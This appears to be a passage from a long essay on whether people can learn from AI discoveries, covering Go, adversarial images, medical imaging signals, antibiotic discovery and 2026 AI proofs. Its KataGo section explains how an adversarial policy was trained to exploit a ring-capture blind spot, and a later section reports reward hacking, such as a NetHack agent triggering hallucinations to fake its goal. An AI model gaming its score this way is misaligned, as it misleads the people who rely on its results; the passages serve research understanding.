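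The best strategy was again to accept losses early. A player who always took the largest immediate gain could get at most ten rewards of 200 points, or 2,000 in total. One who first accepted three losses of 50 could then collect 400 points seven times:

7 × 400 − 3 × 50 = 2,650

In the populations without machines, one person out of 600 discovered the strategy, and four others learned it from that person. It survived to the last generation in 9 of the 15 populations with machines. The average advantage of populations with machines over human-only ones shrank from about 405 points in the first generation of learners to 229 in the fourth.

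This looks like at least a simple kind of understanding. Every network was new to the player, so a memorised route would have been useless in the final test. Between 30 and 50% of people in the later generations also described the strategy in writing, although they knew the next generation would not read their descriptions. People passed the strategy on through demonstrations alone.

Brinkmann and colleagues propose three conditions for a machine's discovery to last. It must be hard enough that people rarely find it themselves, people must be able to learn it and pass it on, and its advantage must be easy to see. Their computer simulation supports the last condition, because machines made a lasting difference when learners copied the best performer but not when they copied someone at random. The 2022 participants could not choose their teacher. The Max Planck Institute for Human Development's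 *AI-Driven Cultural Evolution*, which describes the plan for the later experiment, predicted that letting people choose would make the difference. The two experiments also differed in how much practice people got and how easily they could turn the idea into a rule, so choice may not have been the only cause.

The researchers had to search for a task that met the conditions. In pilot experiments, people found the simple strategies without help from machines and could not learn or pass on ones that required long, exact sequences of moves. The final result therefore shows that discoveries of the right difficulty exist, but it is little evidence of how common they are.

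A new corner pattern in Go easily meets all three conditions because it is only a few moves long, the program shows its value, and thousands of people can copy it. Judgement about a whole board is much harder to pass on by example. Professionals also still have the machines, whereas the experimenters took them away after the first generation, so we can't tell from the game records how much of the new knowledge would survive without the machines.

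## Can a superhuman player miss what an amateur sees?

KataGo is so much stronger than any person that researchers use it to grade professional Go players' moves, but it can lose to a plan that a near-beginner might stop.

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) trained a second program, the attacker, solely to beat KataGo. The attacker learned by playing against a fixed copy of KataGo instead of against itself, and it could use KataGo's network to predict its opponent's replies. Training the attacker took about 14% of the computing used to train KataGo.

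An earlier attacker had won by getting KataGo to pass too soon, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead under the scoring rules for computer Go. The researchers blocked this by forbidding KataGo to pass while the result was undecided. The new attacker found a weakness in how KataGo evaluates groups of stones.

### Capturing a ring

In Go, a player captures a group of connected stones by occupying every empty point next to it (its *liberties*). The attacker starts with a small clump of stones that looks dead, and KataGo surrounds it with stones that join into a ring. The attacker slowly builds a wall around the ring, fills its liberties and captures all of it, which usually decides the game.

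In one game that Wang and colleagues analyse, KataGo estimated its chance of winning at above 90% before move 10, which was reasonable because the attacker had opened badly. The attacker set up its clump on move 20 and, from move 74, spent more than 100 moves surrounding KataGo's ring. Until move 189, KataGo could have saved the ring and won by a huge margin with moves that someone who had played for only a few months might have found. In most of the games it lost, KataGo estimated its chance of winning at above 99% until shortly before the capture, often until the move before.

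Searching more positions before each move helped KataGo, but not enough:

| Positions searched per move | Games | Won by the attacker |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | 50 | 72% |

KataGo is already much stronger than the best human players when it searches 4,096 positions per move. Searching 10 million takes over an hour per move on a good home computer. The researchers took five games that KataGo had lost while searching a million positions per move, returned to the last position in each where it could still have won, and let it search a billion. It chose a losing move in all five. The search relies on the network's estimates, so if it stops before reaching the capture, it will mostly repeat the network's mistake about ring-shaped groups of stones.

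The attacker is poor at Go. It ranked as a novice after playing over 2,300 games against the public on a Go server, and one of the researchers, also a novice, beat it. By the Elo formula, a score of 97.3% against KataGo, which beats professionals, would put the attacker about 620 points above it. The formula works only if one rating per player predicts the results of every pairing, which isn't true here.

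### What KataGo gets wrong

To check that the ring itself was the problem, Wang and colleagues made pairs of positions that differed only in the colour of one stone. Changing that stone broke the ring but did not change the best moves or the safety of any group. Many versions of KataGo still evaluated the two positions very differently. The clearest difference in the network was in a few groups of activations at layer 26, though the error may start in an earlier layer.

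David Wu, KataGo's creator, has suggested that the network judges whether a group is safe by a local method that doesn't carry over to larger groups. KataGo used a *convolutional* network, which builds up its picture of the board from small neighbourhoods. If such a network counted liberties by passing totals from stone to stone, for instance, it might count the same liberties twice in a group that forms a ring. The experiments don't identify the actual procedure.

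Whatever procedure KataGo uses, its results match the rules of Go in nearly all ordinary games, because large rings of stones are very rare. KataGo handles most fights better than a professional, but it apparently lacks the simple, general rule that lets a beginner count the liberties of a group of any shape.

People had noticed the weakness before anyone exploited it. In the forum thread *Kellin Pelrine Beats AI*, KataGo's developer, posting as lightvector, recalls that it was first discovered around 2020 or 2021. He tested other Go programs at the time, including Leela Zero and ELF OpenGo, and found the same weakness in them.

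Kellin Pelrine, the Go expert among the researchers, learned the attack by studying the attacker's games. He then won 14 of 15 games against the strongest program on a public Go server, without a computer's help. He even won after giving it nine extra stones at the start, an advantage with which a professional would beat practically anyone. People can therefore learn the attack, just as grandmasters learned chess ideas from AlphaZero. But Pelrine mainly learned a fact about Go programs, since a competent human opponent would save the ring.

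### Attempts at repair

In December 2022, Wu changed KataGo's training so that about 0.08% of games started from positions with rings. KataGo soon became very good at beating the original attacker. But after Wang and colleagues trained their attacker further against a KataGo network from May 2023, the attacker won 47% of games when KataGo searched 4,096 positions per move.

*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) reports further attacks on KataGo. A network from December 2023, with more than twice as much of this special training, lost 65% of games to a new attacker at the same search setting. Wu then added positions from the new attacks to the training, but a network from May 2024 still lost 56% of games to the next attacker when the network searched 65,536 positions per move. The new rings differed in size and in the shape of the stones inside them, but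 Tseng and colleagues call all these positions easy for a human to handle.

Researchers also tried a more systematic repair, in which KataGo and an attacker took turns training against each other for nine rounds. KataGo learned to beat every attacker it had already met, but the last attacker, which it had not trained against, still won 42% of games when KataGo examined 65,536 positions per move. KataGo seems to have learned about particular kinds of ring without learning what they have in common, whereas a person who understands why one ring is in danger can recognise the next.

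Tseng and colleagues then replaced the convolutional network with a *transformer*, a design that can relate distant points on the board directly. The new program still lost 78% of games to an attacker trained against it, which suggests that the local design was not the whole problem. The researchers therefore suspect self-play, because a program that plays only copies of itself may never have to learn about rings.

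*Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, a 2025 conference paper by Ju and colleagues, complicates this. It compared a convolutional network with one that combines convolution and a transformer. On 24 of the original attacker's games, the attack had a 70% chance of success against the convolutional network and a 24% chance against the combined one. Both had learned from a million games between strong human players, so self-play can't be the only source of the weakness. Large rings are presumably rare in human games too, so neither kind of training teaches a network much about them. The improvement is encouraging, but a defence that works on recorded attacks may still fail against a new attacker, as Wu's did.

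The newest KataGo network that Tseng and colleagues attacked is from May 2024, so their results don't show whether the current one is vulnerable. In ordinary play, KataGo remains well ahead of people. Before his handicap match against KataGo in July 2026, Shin Jin-seo said that beating AI in an even game was "currently impossible", according to International Business Times' *World No. 1 Shin Jin-seo Beats AI KataGo 2-1*. Even with a head start worth roughly 18 points, he lost one game in which his winning chance had passed 99%.

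Shin apparently didn't rely on rings in either of his two wins. Korea JoongAng Daily's *‘Shin-telligence’ beats an actual AI in two-stone handicap Go match* describes a corner sequence of more than 50 moves that he played without error, and a cut through a large white group that secured his lead. In The Korea Times' *Humans strike back* (2026), Shin says KataGo's weakness is that it doesn't take desperate risks when it is behind. That would make sense for a program trained against itself, because a desperate gamble usually works only if the opponent makes a mistake that KataGo wouldn't make.

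KataGo's evaluations also change when no one is attacking it. Its developers publish "opening books" for Go on a small 9-by-9 board, which record its evaluations after very long analysis. *KataGo 9x9 Opening Books update* (2026) reports that the great majority of openings KataGo had rated as drawn are still rated that way, but some evaluations of other moves have changed considerably since 2024. KataGo's evaluations are therefore very good estimates that more analysis can overturn, unlike the entries in an endgame tablebase.

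### When the discovery is a flaw in the test

The attacker was rewarded in training for beating KataGo, the strongest public Go program, and it learned to exploit a flaw in KataGo's play. It won 97 games out of 100, with an opening that no expert would play. Someone who knew only these results might mistake it for a genius.

This can happen wherever a program learns by maximising a score. Training reinforces whatever raises the score, whether that is a brilliant strategy or a way of exploiting a fault in the simulator or scoring rule. Dharna and colleagues collected many such cases from researchers who encountered them.

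Ha and Schmidhuber trained a neural network to imitate the video game *Doom* by predicting what would happen next. They then trained a player entirely inside this imitation, where it had to survive monsters that shoot fireballs. The player achieved a high score by moving in ways that sometimes kept the monsters from ever firing. It could also make a fireball disappear as it began to form. Neither is possible in the real game. The player had found movements for which the imitation made false predictions, and such strategies usually fail in the original.

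In the second case, the scoring rule was faulty. Klissarov and colleagues rewarded a program for reaching a character called the Oracle, who lives several levels down in the dungeon game *NetHack*. The program succeeded in 40% of its attempts, on a task where earlier methods had often failed. But when the researchers looked at its games, they saw that it never went down to the Oracle's level. It stayed on the first level, killed a monster called a yellow mold and ate it, which causes hallucinations. While a player is hallucinating, the game displays each monster as a randomly chosen one that changes every turn. Sooner or later a nearby monster looked like the Oracle, and the scoring rule counted this as success.

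Earlier programs had not found this shortcut. Klissarov and colleagues think their program found it because it explored better and so came across rarer features of the game. A more capable program may need a more carefully designed test, because it is more likely to find flaws in the old one.

A result that looks like a simulator fault can also turn out to be real. In 2014 the physicist Mario Krenn had a program search for experiments that produce complex forms of *entanglement*, a quantum link between particles. He had calculated that the equipment he allowed could produce at most nine dimensions of entanglement, but the program returned a design with ten. After several days of discussion with his supervisor, he realised that the program had rediscovered a technique from the early 1990s that he didn't know. Krenn and his colleagues could then apply the idea to other cases by hand, and laboratories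 have since confirmed some of the resulting predictions.

Krenn's ten dimensions and the vanishing fireballs would have looked equally suspicious at first, but only Krenn's result held outside the program that produced it.

A program that succeeds in the real world may still miss something that its score leaves out. DeepMind and Swiss physicists trained a program to control the plasma in a fusion reactor, with a score that rewarded stable plasma but didn't account for wear on the machine. To the physicists' surprise, the program kept the plasma stable by using magnetic coils that were there for another purpose. But this put so much mechanical strain on the reactor that the physicists asked the team never to do it again.

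### How much a strong record says about one move

KataGo's failure with rings shows that superhuman results don't require a correct understanding of the game. People tend to acquire related skills together, so anyone who can beat professionals at Go can also tell when a large group is about to die. KataGo can beat professionals and still miss this. Inferring a program's other abilities from its wins is therefore risky, and so is inferring from AlphaZero's results that it had grasped some deeper truth about chess.

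A rare blind spot doesn't make a program's other judgements unreliable. KataGo's misjudgement of ring-shaped groups has little bearing on the corner sequences it recommends, and professionals who studied such programs started to play better. People have blind spots too, as their neglect of the fifth-line shoulder hit showed.

A little arithmetic shows how great strength and a gross error can coexist. Suppose KataGo scores 0.99 in ordinary games and 0.03 in games with a large ring, and that a share r of its games have one. Its average score is

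0.99(1 − r) + 0.03r = 0.99 − 0.96r

If one game in 10,000 has a ring, the average score is 0.9899, and nobody would notice the flaw from the results. An opponent who can create a ring in every game raises r to 1 and lowers the score to 0.03. So a good average is reassuring only if the new case resembles the old ones and nobody is choosing it to cause a failure.

A system's surprising recommendations can be wrong more often than its overall error rate suggests. Suppose a system makes 10,000 recommendations, 10 of which are serious errors, and experts find 100 of the 10,000 surprising, including all 10 errors. These numbers are invented, and the true proportions will differ between fields. In this example, the system is right 99.9% of the time overall, but only 90% of the time when it surprises an expert. An expert who rejected every surprising recommendation would avoid 10 errors but lose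 90 good ideas, so surprise is a better reason to check a recommendation than to reject it.

The system's confidence may not reveal its mistakes, since KataGo put its chance of winning at over 99% in games it was about to lose. Checking against a similar system doesn't help much either, because several Go programs misjudged rings of stones in the same way.

It may help more to ask what a human's doubt is based on. The commentators who thought move 37 was a mistake were relying on a convention. An amateur watching KataGo lose its ring of stones could have shown, move by move, how the opponent would capture them. An objection backed by a specific sequence of moves deserves an answer even when it comes from a much weaker player.

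## Do neural networks use signals in images and molecules that people cannot see?

Unlike a Go board, a photograph may contain patterns too faint for any person to notice, so machines could literally perceive things in images that people cannot.

### Learning from labels that look wrong

An *adversarial example* is an input that someone has altered slightly to make a network give a wrong answer. The change to an image can be so small that people don't notice it. In a well-known case, a network labelled an altered photograph of a panda as a gibbon with 99.3% confidence. Many researchers regarded such errors as a defect, a sign that networks had learned accidental noise in their training images. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019), Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues proposed that the alterations use patterns that really help to tell natural images apart.

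The researchers tested this with training images whose labels would look wrong to a person. For example, they might alter a photograph of a dog imperceptibly until an ordinary network classified it as a cat, then label it "cat". They trained a new network on these images and tested it on ordinary photographs with correct labels.

In one version they chose each new label at random. In another they followed a fixed rule, so that every dog might become a cat. They used CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny pictures in ten classes, and a simplified version of ImageNet, which has larger photographs. The new networks classified this many ordinary test images correctly:

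| Training images | CIFAR-10 | Simplified ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered, new labels at random | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered, new labels by a fixed rule | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Random guessing would score 10% on CIFAR-10. The fixed rule is the harder test because the training images that look like dogs to people are labeled "cat". A network that learned only from what people can see would call real dogs cats and score close to zero. The network trained under this rule scored 43.7%, so it must have learned something useful from the invisible changes.

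The invisible patterns are what Ilyas and colleagues call useful but non-robust features. The researchers define a feature as a function f that turns an image x into a number. A feature is *useful* if the average of y · f(x) is above zero, where the label y is +1 for one class and −1 for the other. It is *robust* if the average stays above zero after an opponent makes the most damaging small change allowed to each image.

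A simplified calculation shows how a pattern can be both predictive and invisible. A CIFAR-10 image has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each, or 3,072 numbers. Suppose that every number in images of one class is raised by a tenth of its usual random variation, and that these variations are independent. In units of that variation, the total rises by about 307, while its random variation is only √3,072, or about 55. A network that adds up all the numbers can easily tell the classes apart, although no single pixel is enough to identify the class. An attacker can erase the difference by lowering every number by the same tiny amount. Pixels in real images aren't independent, so the real effect would be weaker.

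### Features or artefacts?

The philosopher Cameron Buckner accepts that these patterns are more than noise, but doubts that usefulness alone makes them real features of cats and dogs. In *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020), he suggests that they may be *artefacts*, by-products of the way an instrument processes its input. A lens flare in a photograph is good evidence of where the light was coming from, but there was no flare in the scene. Photographers aren't misled by flares because they know how lenses produce them, but nobody has a comparable theory for neural networks.

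Buckner also doesn't think that a pattern must be an artefact just because people can't see it. Many birds have an extra type of colour receptor and can see strong contrasts in plumage that looks uniformly dull to people. To separate real features from artefacts, he recommends checking whether very different methods find the same pattern, and whether acting on the pattern changes anything else. For example, painting a lens flare out of a photo doesn't move the lamp that caused it.

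Li, Wang and colleagues carried out a version of the first check in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023). Researchers already knew that the patterns carry over between networks of different designs, so Li and colleagues varied the kind of training instead. Some networks learned from labels, and others learned to fill in hidden parts of an image, remove noise from it, or match altered versions of the same picture. The team then measured how much of its usual accuracy each network kept when its training images contained only one type of feature. In the worst of the four cases on CIFAR-10, the networks kept 79% of their usual accuracy with robust features and 31% with the invisible patterns.

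Li and colleagues conclude that the patterns are shortcuts peculiar to one kind of training. The result counts against treating the patterns as basic properties of the objects, but I don't think it shows that they are unreal. A network that learns to fill in missing parts of a picture gains little by keeping a very faint pattern, even one that reliably appears in pictures of cats.

Another explanation places much of the strangeness inside the network. Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, start from the idea that a network stores more features than it has separate activations, so the features have to overlap. This is called *superposition*. It normally does little harm because few features are active at once. But if someone nudges 100 unrelated features by 0.1 each, and each overlaps with the "cat" feature by 0.1, the "cat" feature rises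 by

100 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 1

which could be as much as a real cat would produce. In small artificial networks, Gorton and Lewis found that more overlap generally made attacks more effective and that training against attacks reduced the overlap. They had no way to change the overlap directly in a realistic image network, so they can't say how much it explains there. They think the relabelled images could teach a new network about real cats because the alterations contained a jumble of useful features.

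The useful information in the relabelling experiment therefore seems to come from the images, but its noise-like form may come largely from the network. This information is at the *checkable only* level because anyone can repeat the experiment, but nobody can say what the patterns correspond to in a cat. The patterns still look like noise when magnified.

### People are slightly swayed too

People may be able to see some of these patterns. Zhou and Firestone's *Humans can decipher adversarial images* (2019) reported that people could often guess which label a machine had given to an adversarial image. Dujmović and colleagues' *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* (2020) found that agreement between people and machines dropped to near chance after controlling for the choice of images and answers. Many of the images had visible patterns, so people could make educated guesses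 from colours and other superficial clues.

Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023), in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, used much fainter changes. In one experiment, they took a photograph that showed neither a cat nor a truck, for example, and altered one copy towards "cat" and another towards "truck". People could look for as long as they liked before choosing the copy that seemed more like a cat. The answers shifted when the researchers asked about trucks instead, so people weren't simply picking the more distorted copy.

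When no colour value had changed by more than 2 steps on a scale from 0 to 255, people chose the intended copy in 52% of trials. A network that had played no part in creating the changes chose it in 85.3%. The human result was only two percentage points above chance, too small an effect to be useful to any one viewer, but with 389 participants it was too consistent to be luck. At least some of the signals that networks detect therefore also affect human vision, though very weakly.

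### A patient's sex in a photograph of the eye

In medicine, the hidden signals reveal facts about people that researchers can check against records. For *Predicting Cardiovascular Risk Factors from Retinal Fundus Photographs using Deep Learning* (2017), Poplin and colleagues trained networks on photographs of the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye, from 284,335 patients. The networks could tell men from women with an area under the curve (AUC) of 0.97, which means they gave a randomly chosen man a higher "male" score than a randomly chosen woman 97% of the time. Guessing would do so 50% of the time.

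Ophthalmologists can't identify a patient's sex from a retinal image better than chance, according to *AI-Assisted identification of sex-specific patterns in diabetic retinopathy using retinal fundus images* (2025). But they have no reason to learn, since a patient's sex is normally in the medical record. Their failure therefore doesn't establish that people can't see the signs.

Researchers proposed many explanations for how a neural network could tell a person's sex from a photograph of the retina, including the shape of the blood vessels and, less seriously, traces of mascara. In *Factors in Color Fundus Photographs That Can Be Used by Humans* (2020), Dieck, Ibarra and colleagues tested an explanation based on genetics. Most women have two X chromosomes and each cell switches one of them off, which might leave a patchwork pattern in the retina. If the network relied on this pattern, it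 should misclassify women who have only one X chromosome. It classified 33 of 36 such patients as female, so the researchers rejected the idea.

They had more success when they covered small parts of each photograph and watched how the network's answer changed. This drew their attention to the area where the blood vessels enter the eye, and they found that the angle between certain vessels differed between the sexes. They then posted an online quiz with a short lesson on these signs, 50 practice photographs with feedback and 50 test photographs. The 210 people who completed it averaged 54%, with ophthalmologists doing no better than the others, while the researchers' network scored 82.9%.

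Dieck and colleagues also mention that the best participants reached about 70%, but if everyone's true ability were 54%, luck alone would lift three or four people out of 210 to that score on a test of 50 photographs. The lesson therefore had a real but very small effect.

In *Artificial intelligence as a gateway to scientific discovery*, Delavari, Ozturan and colleagues (2023) used a neural network to generate hypotheses. They trained it to recognise sex from retinal photographs, then used maps of the regions that influenced its predictions to list possible differences between men and women. They narrowed the list using 100 new photographs and tested the remaining differences on another 400. In men, the area around the optic disc, where the optic nerve leaves the eye, was darker on average, and the blood vessels had more branches. These differences appeared even though the people in the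 test photographs averaged 43 years old, considerably younger than those in the training photographs.

The differences were small. The largest had an effect size d of 0.299, which means that the averages for men and women were 0.299 standard deviations apart. If such a measurement follows a bell curve, it gives on its own an AUC of

Φ(d / √2) = Φ(0.211) ≈ 0.58

where Φ is the share of a bell curve below a given point. An AUC of 0.97 requires a d of about 2.66. Independent signs combine as the square root of the sum of their squares, so it would take (2.66 / 0.299)², or about 79, equally strong signs to get there. The title of Vancouver Coastal Health Research Institute's *Novel AI model explains retinal sex difference* (2024) therefore promises too much.

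But the calculation also suggests why people find the task so hard. The network may be adding up dozens of weak signs, each of which a person could measure. Yamashita and colleagues had already reached an AUC of 0.779 by combining several known measurements, such as vessel angles and the colour around the optic disc. *Three-year changes in sex judgment using color fundus parameters* lists some of the differences, including a more oval optic disc in women. If the rest of the network's advantage comes from more signs of this kind, that advantage is more like doing a longer calculation than having a special sense.

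Most of the signal that neural networks use to predict sex from retinal photographs seems to lie in the eye itself, though some may depend on the photographs. In *Predicting sex from retinal fundus photographs using automated deep learning*, Korot, Pontikos and colleagues (2021) found that accuracy fell from 86.5% to 78.6% on images from another source. People have learned to measure part of the signal, so that part is *teachable*, but the rest is still *checkable only*.

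### Race in X-rays

Radiologists generally believed that nobody could tell a patient's race from an X-ray. In *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022) trained networks to predict patients' self-reported race. The networks reached AUCs of 0.91 to 0.99 on X-rays, including some from hospitals that had supplied no training images. The researchers define race as a social category, so it was unclear what in an X-ray the networks could be using.

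The researchers ruled out several simple explanations. Body-mass index alone gave an AUC of 0.55, patients' diagnoses gave at most 0.61, and age, sex, disease and build combined gave about 0.65. The networks still worked when the researchers removed the brightest parts of the image, which show dense bone, and in most cases they did nearly as well with a ninth of the picture as with the whole. They also worked on images filtered so heavily that people could not make out any anatomy.

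Gichoya and colleagues doubted that the signal came from the way hospitals take X-rays, because the networks performed well across hospitals and on images from a single place or type of equipment. But William Lotter's *Acquisition parameters influence AI recognition of race in chest x-rays* (2024) found that technical settings do contribute to the signal. Changes to an image's contrast and field of view shifted the networks' predictions of race, and some of the technical differences reflected uneven practices in the original hospital data.

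These findings are compatible. If many hospitals vary their imaging between groups of patients in similar ways, a network that relies on those differences will also do well at a new hospital. Part of the signal comes from the instrument and how people use it, and this part is *teachable*, because a radiographer can understand and correct it. Lotter doesn't claim that the settings explain everything. The source of the rest is unknown, and it remains *checkable only*.

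The distinction matters for treatment. Earlier research had found that diagnostic networks more often labelled ill Black patients as healthy, and Lotter reduced this kind of bias by correcting for the technical differences. In other cases, a network's entire success may come from the dataset. *AI pitfalls and what not to do* describes networks that seemed to diagnose COVID-19 or pneumonia but had learned to recognise which hospital an image came from, so their success revealed nothing new about the disease.

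### What the network saw in halicin

Halicin is the main example in *The Age of AI* of something humans perhaps cannot detect. *A Deep Learning Approach to Antibiotic Discovery* (2020) describes how it was discovered. Stokes and colleagues tested 2,335 molecules in the laboratory to see which stopped the bacterium *E. coli* from growing. They gave a network each molecule's structure (its atoms and the bonds between them), some standard chemical properties, and the test result.

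The trained network then scored about 6,000 molecules that other researchers had developed or studied as drugs. Stokes and colleagues tested the 99 it rated highest, and 51 of them stopped the bacteria from growing. One was halicin, which researchers had investigated as a diabetes treatment. Its structure was unlike that of existing antibiotics, and it cured mice of infections that resist many common drugs.

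Chemists could see everything that the network received, since they can draw halicin's atoms and bonds on paper. But they lacked a rule for telling which structures kill bacteria, and the time to test every molecule. Laboratory work suggested that halicin kills by disrupting the difference in acidity across the bacterial membrane that helps to power the cell. That mechanism doesn't explain why the network gave halicin a high score.

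Wong and colleagues addressed that second question for newer networks in *Discovery of a structural class of antibiotics with explainable deep learning* (2024). They tested about 39,000 molecules against *Staphylococcus aureus*, a common cause of infections, and measured whether the molecules also harmed human cells. Their networks then scored over 12 million others. For promising molecules, a search program gradually cut away atoms and bonds to find a small fragment that the network would still rate highly by itself. The researchers call such a fragment a *rationale*.

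Wong and colleagues bought and tested 283 molecules, and those that shared certain rationales, the parts of a molecule that matter to the network's score, were more likely to work. One group with a common structure killed strains of *S. aureus* that resist the antibiotic methicillin, and a member of the group reduced infections in mice. The signal was therefore in the molecules, and it is *teachable* because a chemist who knows the structure can look for it in others. But a rationale doesn't explain how that part of the molecule harms bacteria. Because Wong and colleagues used new networks, their work also doesn't show what led the earlier network to halicin. That prediction remains *checkable only*, even though chemists now understand a good deal about the drug.

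### New biomarkers from inside a model

A *biomarker* is a measurable sign of disease or another bodily condition. Researchers hope to find new ones by examining what a scientific model has learned, but clear successes are still rare. *The Clinical Significance of Imaging Biomarkers Discoverable by Anomaly Detection Methods* (2026), by Wittmann, Seeböck and colleagues, reviews programs that search retinal images for anything abnormal without learning from experts' labels. These programs can find established signs of disease, but discovering new ones is still mostly a prospect. MIT's Picower Institute reports that a 2026 model called FINGERS-7B has identified new biomarkers for the stage of Alzheimer's disease before memory problems begin.

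The best-documented recent case also concerns Alzheimer's. *Using Interpretability to Identify a Novel Class of Alzheimer's Biomarkers*, published by the AI company Goodfire in January 2026, examines Pleiades, a model trained on human DNA, including fragments that dying cells release into the blood. Another program used Pleiades' output to distinguish people with Alzheimer's from healthy people. Earlier research had linked the disease to *methylation*, chemical tags on DNA that affect which genes are active, so the researchers expected the model to rely on these tags.

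The researchers used a *sparse autoencoder*, which breaks a network's activations down into separate patterns. Nine patterns accounted for most of the model's ability to detect Alzheimer's, and all nine followed the length of the DNA fragments. They then built a simple formula, without the large model, from 11 measurements of fragment length. On people from a separate study, the formula reached an AUC of 0.78, compared with 0.55 for a similar formula based on methylation.

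But the separate study had only 25 people. The 95% confidence intervals are 0.56 to 0.95 for fragment length and 0.29 to 0.79 for methylation, so methylation could be just as good. The researchers also chose the 11 measurements from 2,478 candidates using data from 81 people, which makes it easy to pick up chance patterns.

Goodfire acknowledges that fragment length may reflect the disease or how the data were collected, and it isn't yet possible to tell which. If the signal holds up in larger groups, it will be an example of something people had overlooked. Laboratories could already measure the length of DNA fragments, and cancer researchers were using it to look for tumours, but nobody had systematically tried it for Alzheimer's.

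## Do people understand the proofs and designs that AI now produces?

In mathematics, people can check an AI's proof and then ask whether anyone understands it. With X-rays and DNA fragments, they first have to find out whether the network is using a real signal or a quirk of the data. AI systems settled several famous mathematical problems in 2026, and these cases give some evidence of how long people take to understand such results.

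### The Jacobian conjecture

On 20 July 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, announced in a post that the *Jacobian conjecture* was false. He had found a counterexample with the company's model Fable 5. Monash Lens' *‘hello there the jacobian conjecture is false thanx’* takes its title from his post.

The conjecture is about maps that move each point (x, y, z) to a new point using polynomials, formulas built from addition and multiplication. The *Jacobian determinant* measures how much such a map stretches volumes near each point. If this determinant is the same nonzero number everywhere, the map can be undone near any point, because neighbouring points stay distinct. The conjecture was that the map can then be undone everywhere, so two different points never land in the same place.

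The counterexample sends (x, y, z) to the point with these three coordinates:

- (1 + xy)³z + y²(1 + xy)(4 + 3xy)
- y + 3x(1 + xy)²z + 3xy²(4 + 3xy)
- 2x − 3x²y − x³z

Its determinant is −2 everywhere. But the points (0, 0, −1/4), (1, −3/2, 13/2) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2) all land on (−1/4, 0, 0). Take (1, −3/2, 13/2). Here xy is −3/2, so 1 + xy and 4 + 3xy are both −1/2, and the formulas give

- −13/16 + 9/16 = −1/4
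- −3/2 + 39/8 − 27/8 = 0
- 2 + 9/2 − 13/2 = 0

The determinant takes more algebra, but a student could check it in an afternoon. *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture* (Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz, 2026) confirmed the result with proof-checking software on the day of the announcement.

Finding the map is harder. In *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026), a post on his blog What's new, the mathematician Terence Tao compares the number of conditions the map must satisfy with the number of adjustable coefficients. Three general polynomials of degree seven have 360 coefficients between them. Their Jacobian determinant can have degree 18, and for it to be constant, 1,329 of its coefficients must vanish. (Tao's post has 1,299, apparently a slip.) With so many more conditions than adjustable coefficients, one would not expect a solution,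 and Tao thought brute force was very unlikely to find one.

Tao wrote this the day after the announcement, and by then people had already worked out where the map comes from. The product of a linear polynomial L and a quadratic polynomial Q is a cubic. Most cubics split into three different linear factors A, B and C, so the same cubic comes from three pairs: A and BC, B and AC, or C and AB. Someone who sees only the product can't tell which pair produced it unless they already know roughly what L and Q were. That knowledge is enough if L and Q have no common factor, because a small change in the product then changes each factor only slightly. Apart from scale, multiplication can therefore be undone locally but not globally, which is why the map sends three points to the same place.

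L and Q have five coefficients in total, and two conditions reduce the dimensions from five to three. The resulting surface needs to be equivalent to ordinary three-dimensional space, and for one choice of conditions it is. Tao proves this by calculation but says he has no completely satisfactory geometric explanation for it.

Zepeda-Rodriguez, Kreinovich and Nguyen attempted a different explanation in *Jacobian Conjecture*. They account for which combinations of x, y and z appear in the formulas, but leave the numbers in front of them as an open problem. Tao's construction produces essentially the original map, including those numbers, so anyone who accepts it as an explanation has the numbers explained too.

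On 20 July the counterexample was at the *checkable only* level. A day later most of it was *teachable*, and a school pupil could follow the central idea. The explanation doesn't cover how Fable found the map, but people can understand why the map works without knowing that.

### Unit distances and exponential time

Two months earlier, an OpenAI model had disproved a conjecture by Paul Erdős about how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. Erdős had thought in 1946 that no arrangement could produce many more such pairs than a suitably scaled grid. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* calls this the first time a language model had resolved a somewhat famous problem. Nine outside mathematicians verified the proof, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning...* (May 2026). People could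 evidently follow the argument well enough to check it, but someone can follow each step without understanding why the conjecture fails.

There is better evidence of understanding for the *Exponential Time Hypothesis*, which OpenAI and Anthropic both refuted in October. It concerns 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether a logical formula with three variables in each clause can be true. Trying every combination of n variables takes 2ⁿ attempts. The hypothesis said that no method needs fewer than 2^(cn) steps, for some fixed c above zero. According to Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), by the computer scientist Lance Fortnow, OpenAI's method has an exponent of the order of

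n × (log log n) / √(log n)

The factor after n shrinks towards zero, so it eventually falls below any fixed c, but it shrinks extremely slowly. With base-2 logarithms, and ignoring the constant that such formulas leave out, it is still about 0.97 for a million variables. The result matters far more to theorists than to people who need to solve a formula.

By the time Fortnow wrote, in the same week as OpenAI's announcement, Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali had each posted a simpler proof. Both gave up the best possible speed to make the argument easier to follow, and Fortnow recommended O'Donnell's version to anyone who wanted to understand it. Bernardo Subercaseaux had already used the result to derive a new fact about how quickly one kind of theoretical computer can simulate another, which is better evidence of understanding than checking the proof.

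The explanations became simpler over time. By 21 November, Siggy (2026) had outlined the argument in *The disproof of the Exponential Time Hypothesis*, on a blog that also covers philosophy and origami. A week later, the mathematical consultant John D. Cook described a newer, elementary refutation (*An elementary refutation of ETH*, 2026). Specialists had studied the hypothesis since 1999 without finding the algorithm, but they simplified it within days of having it. This suggests that most of the idea was within their abilities and they had overlooked it.

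### What a proof checker establishes

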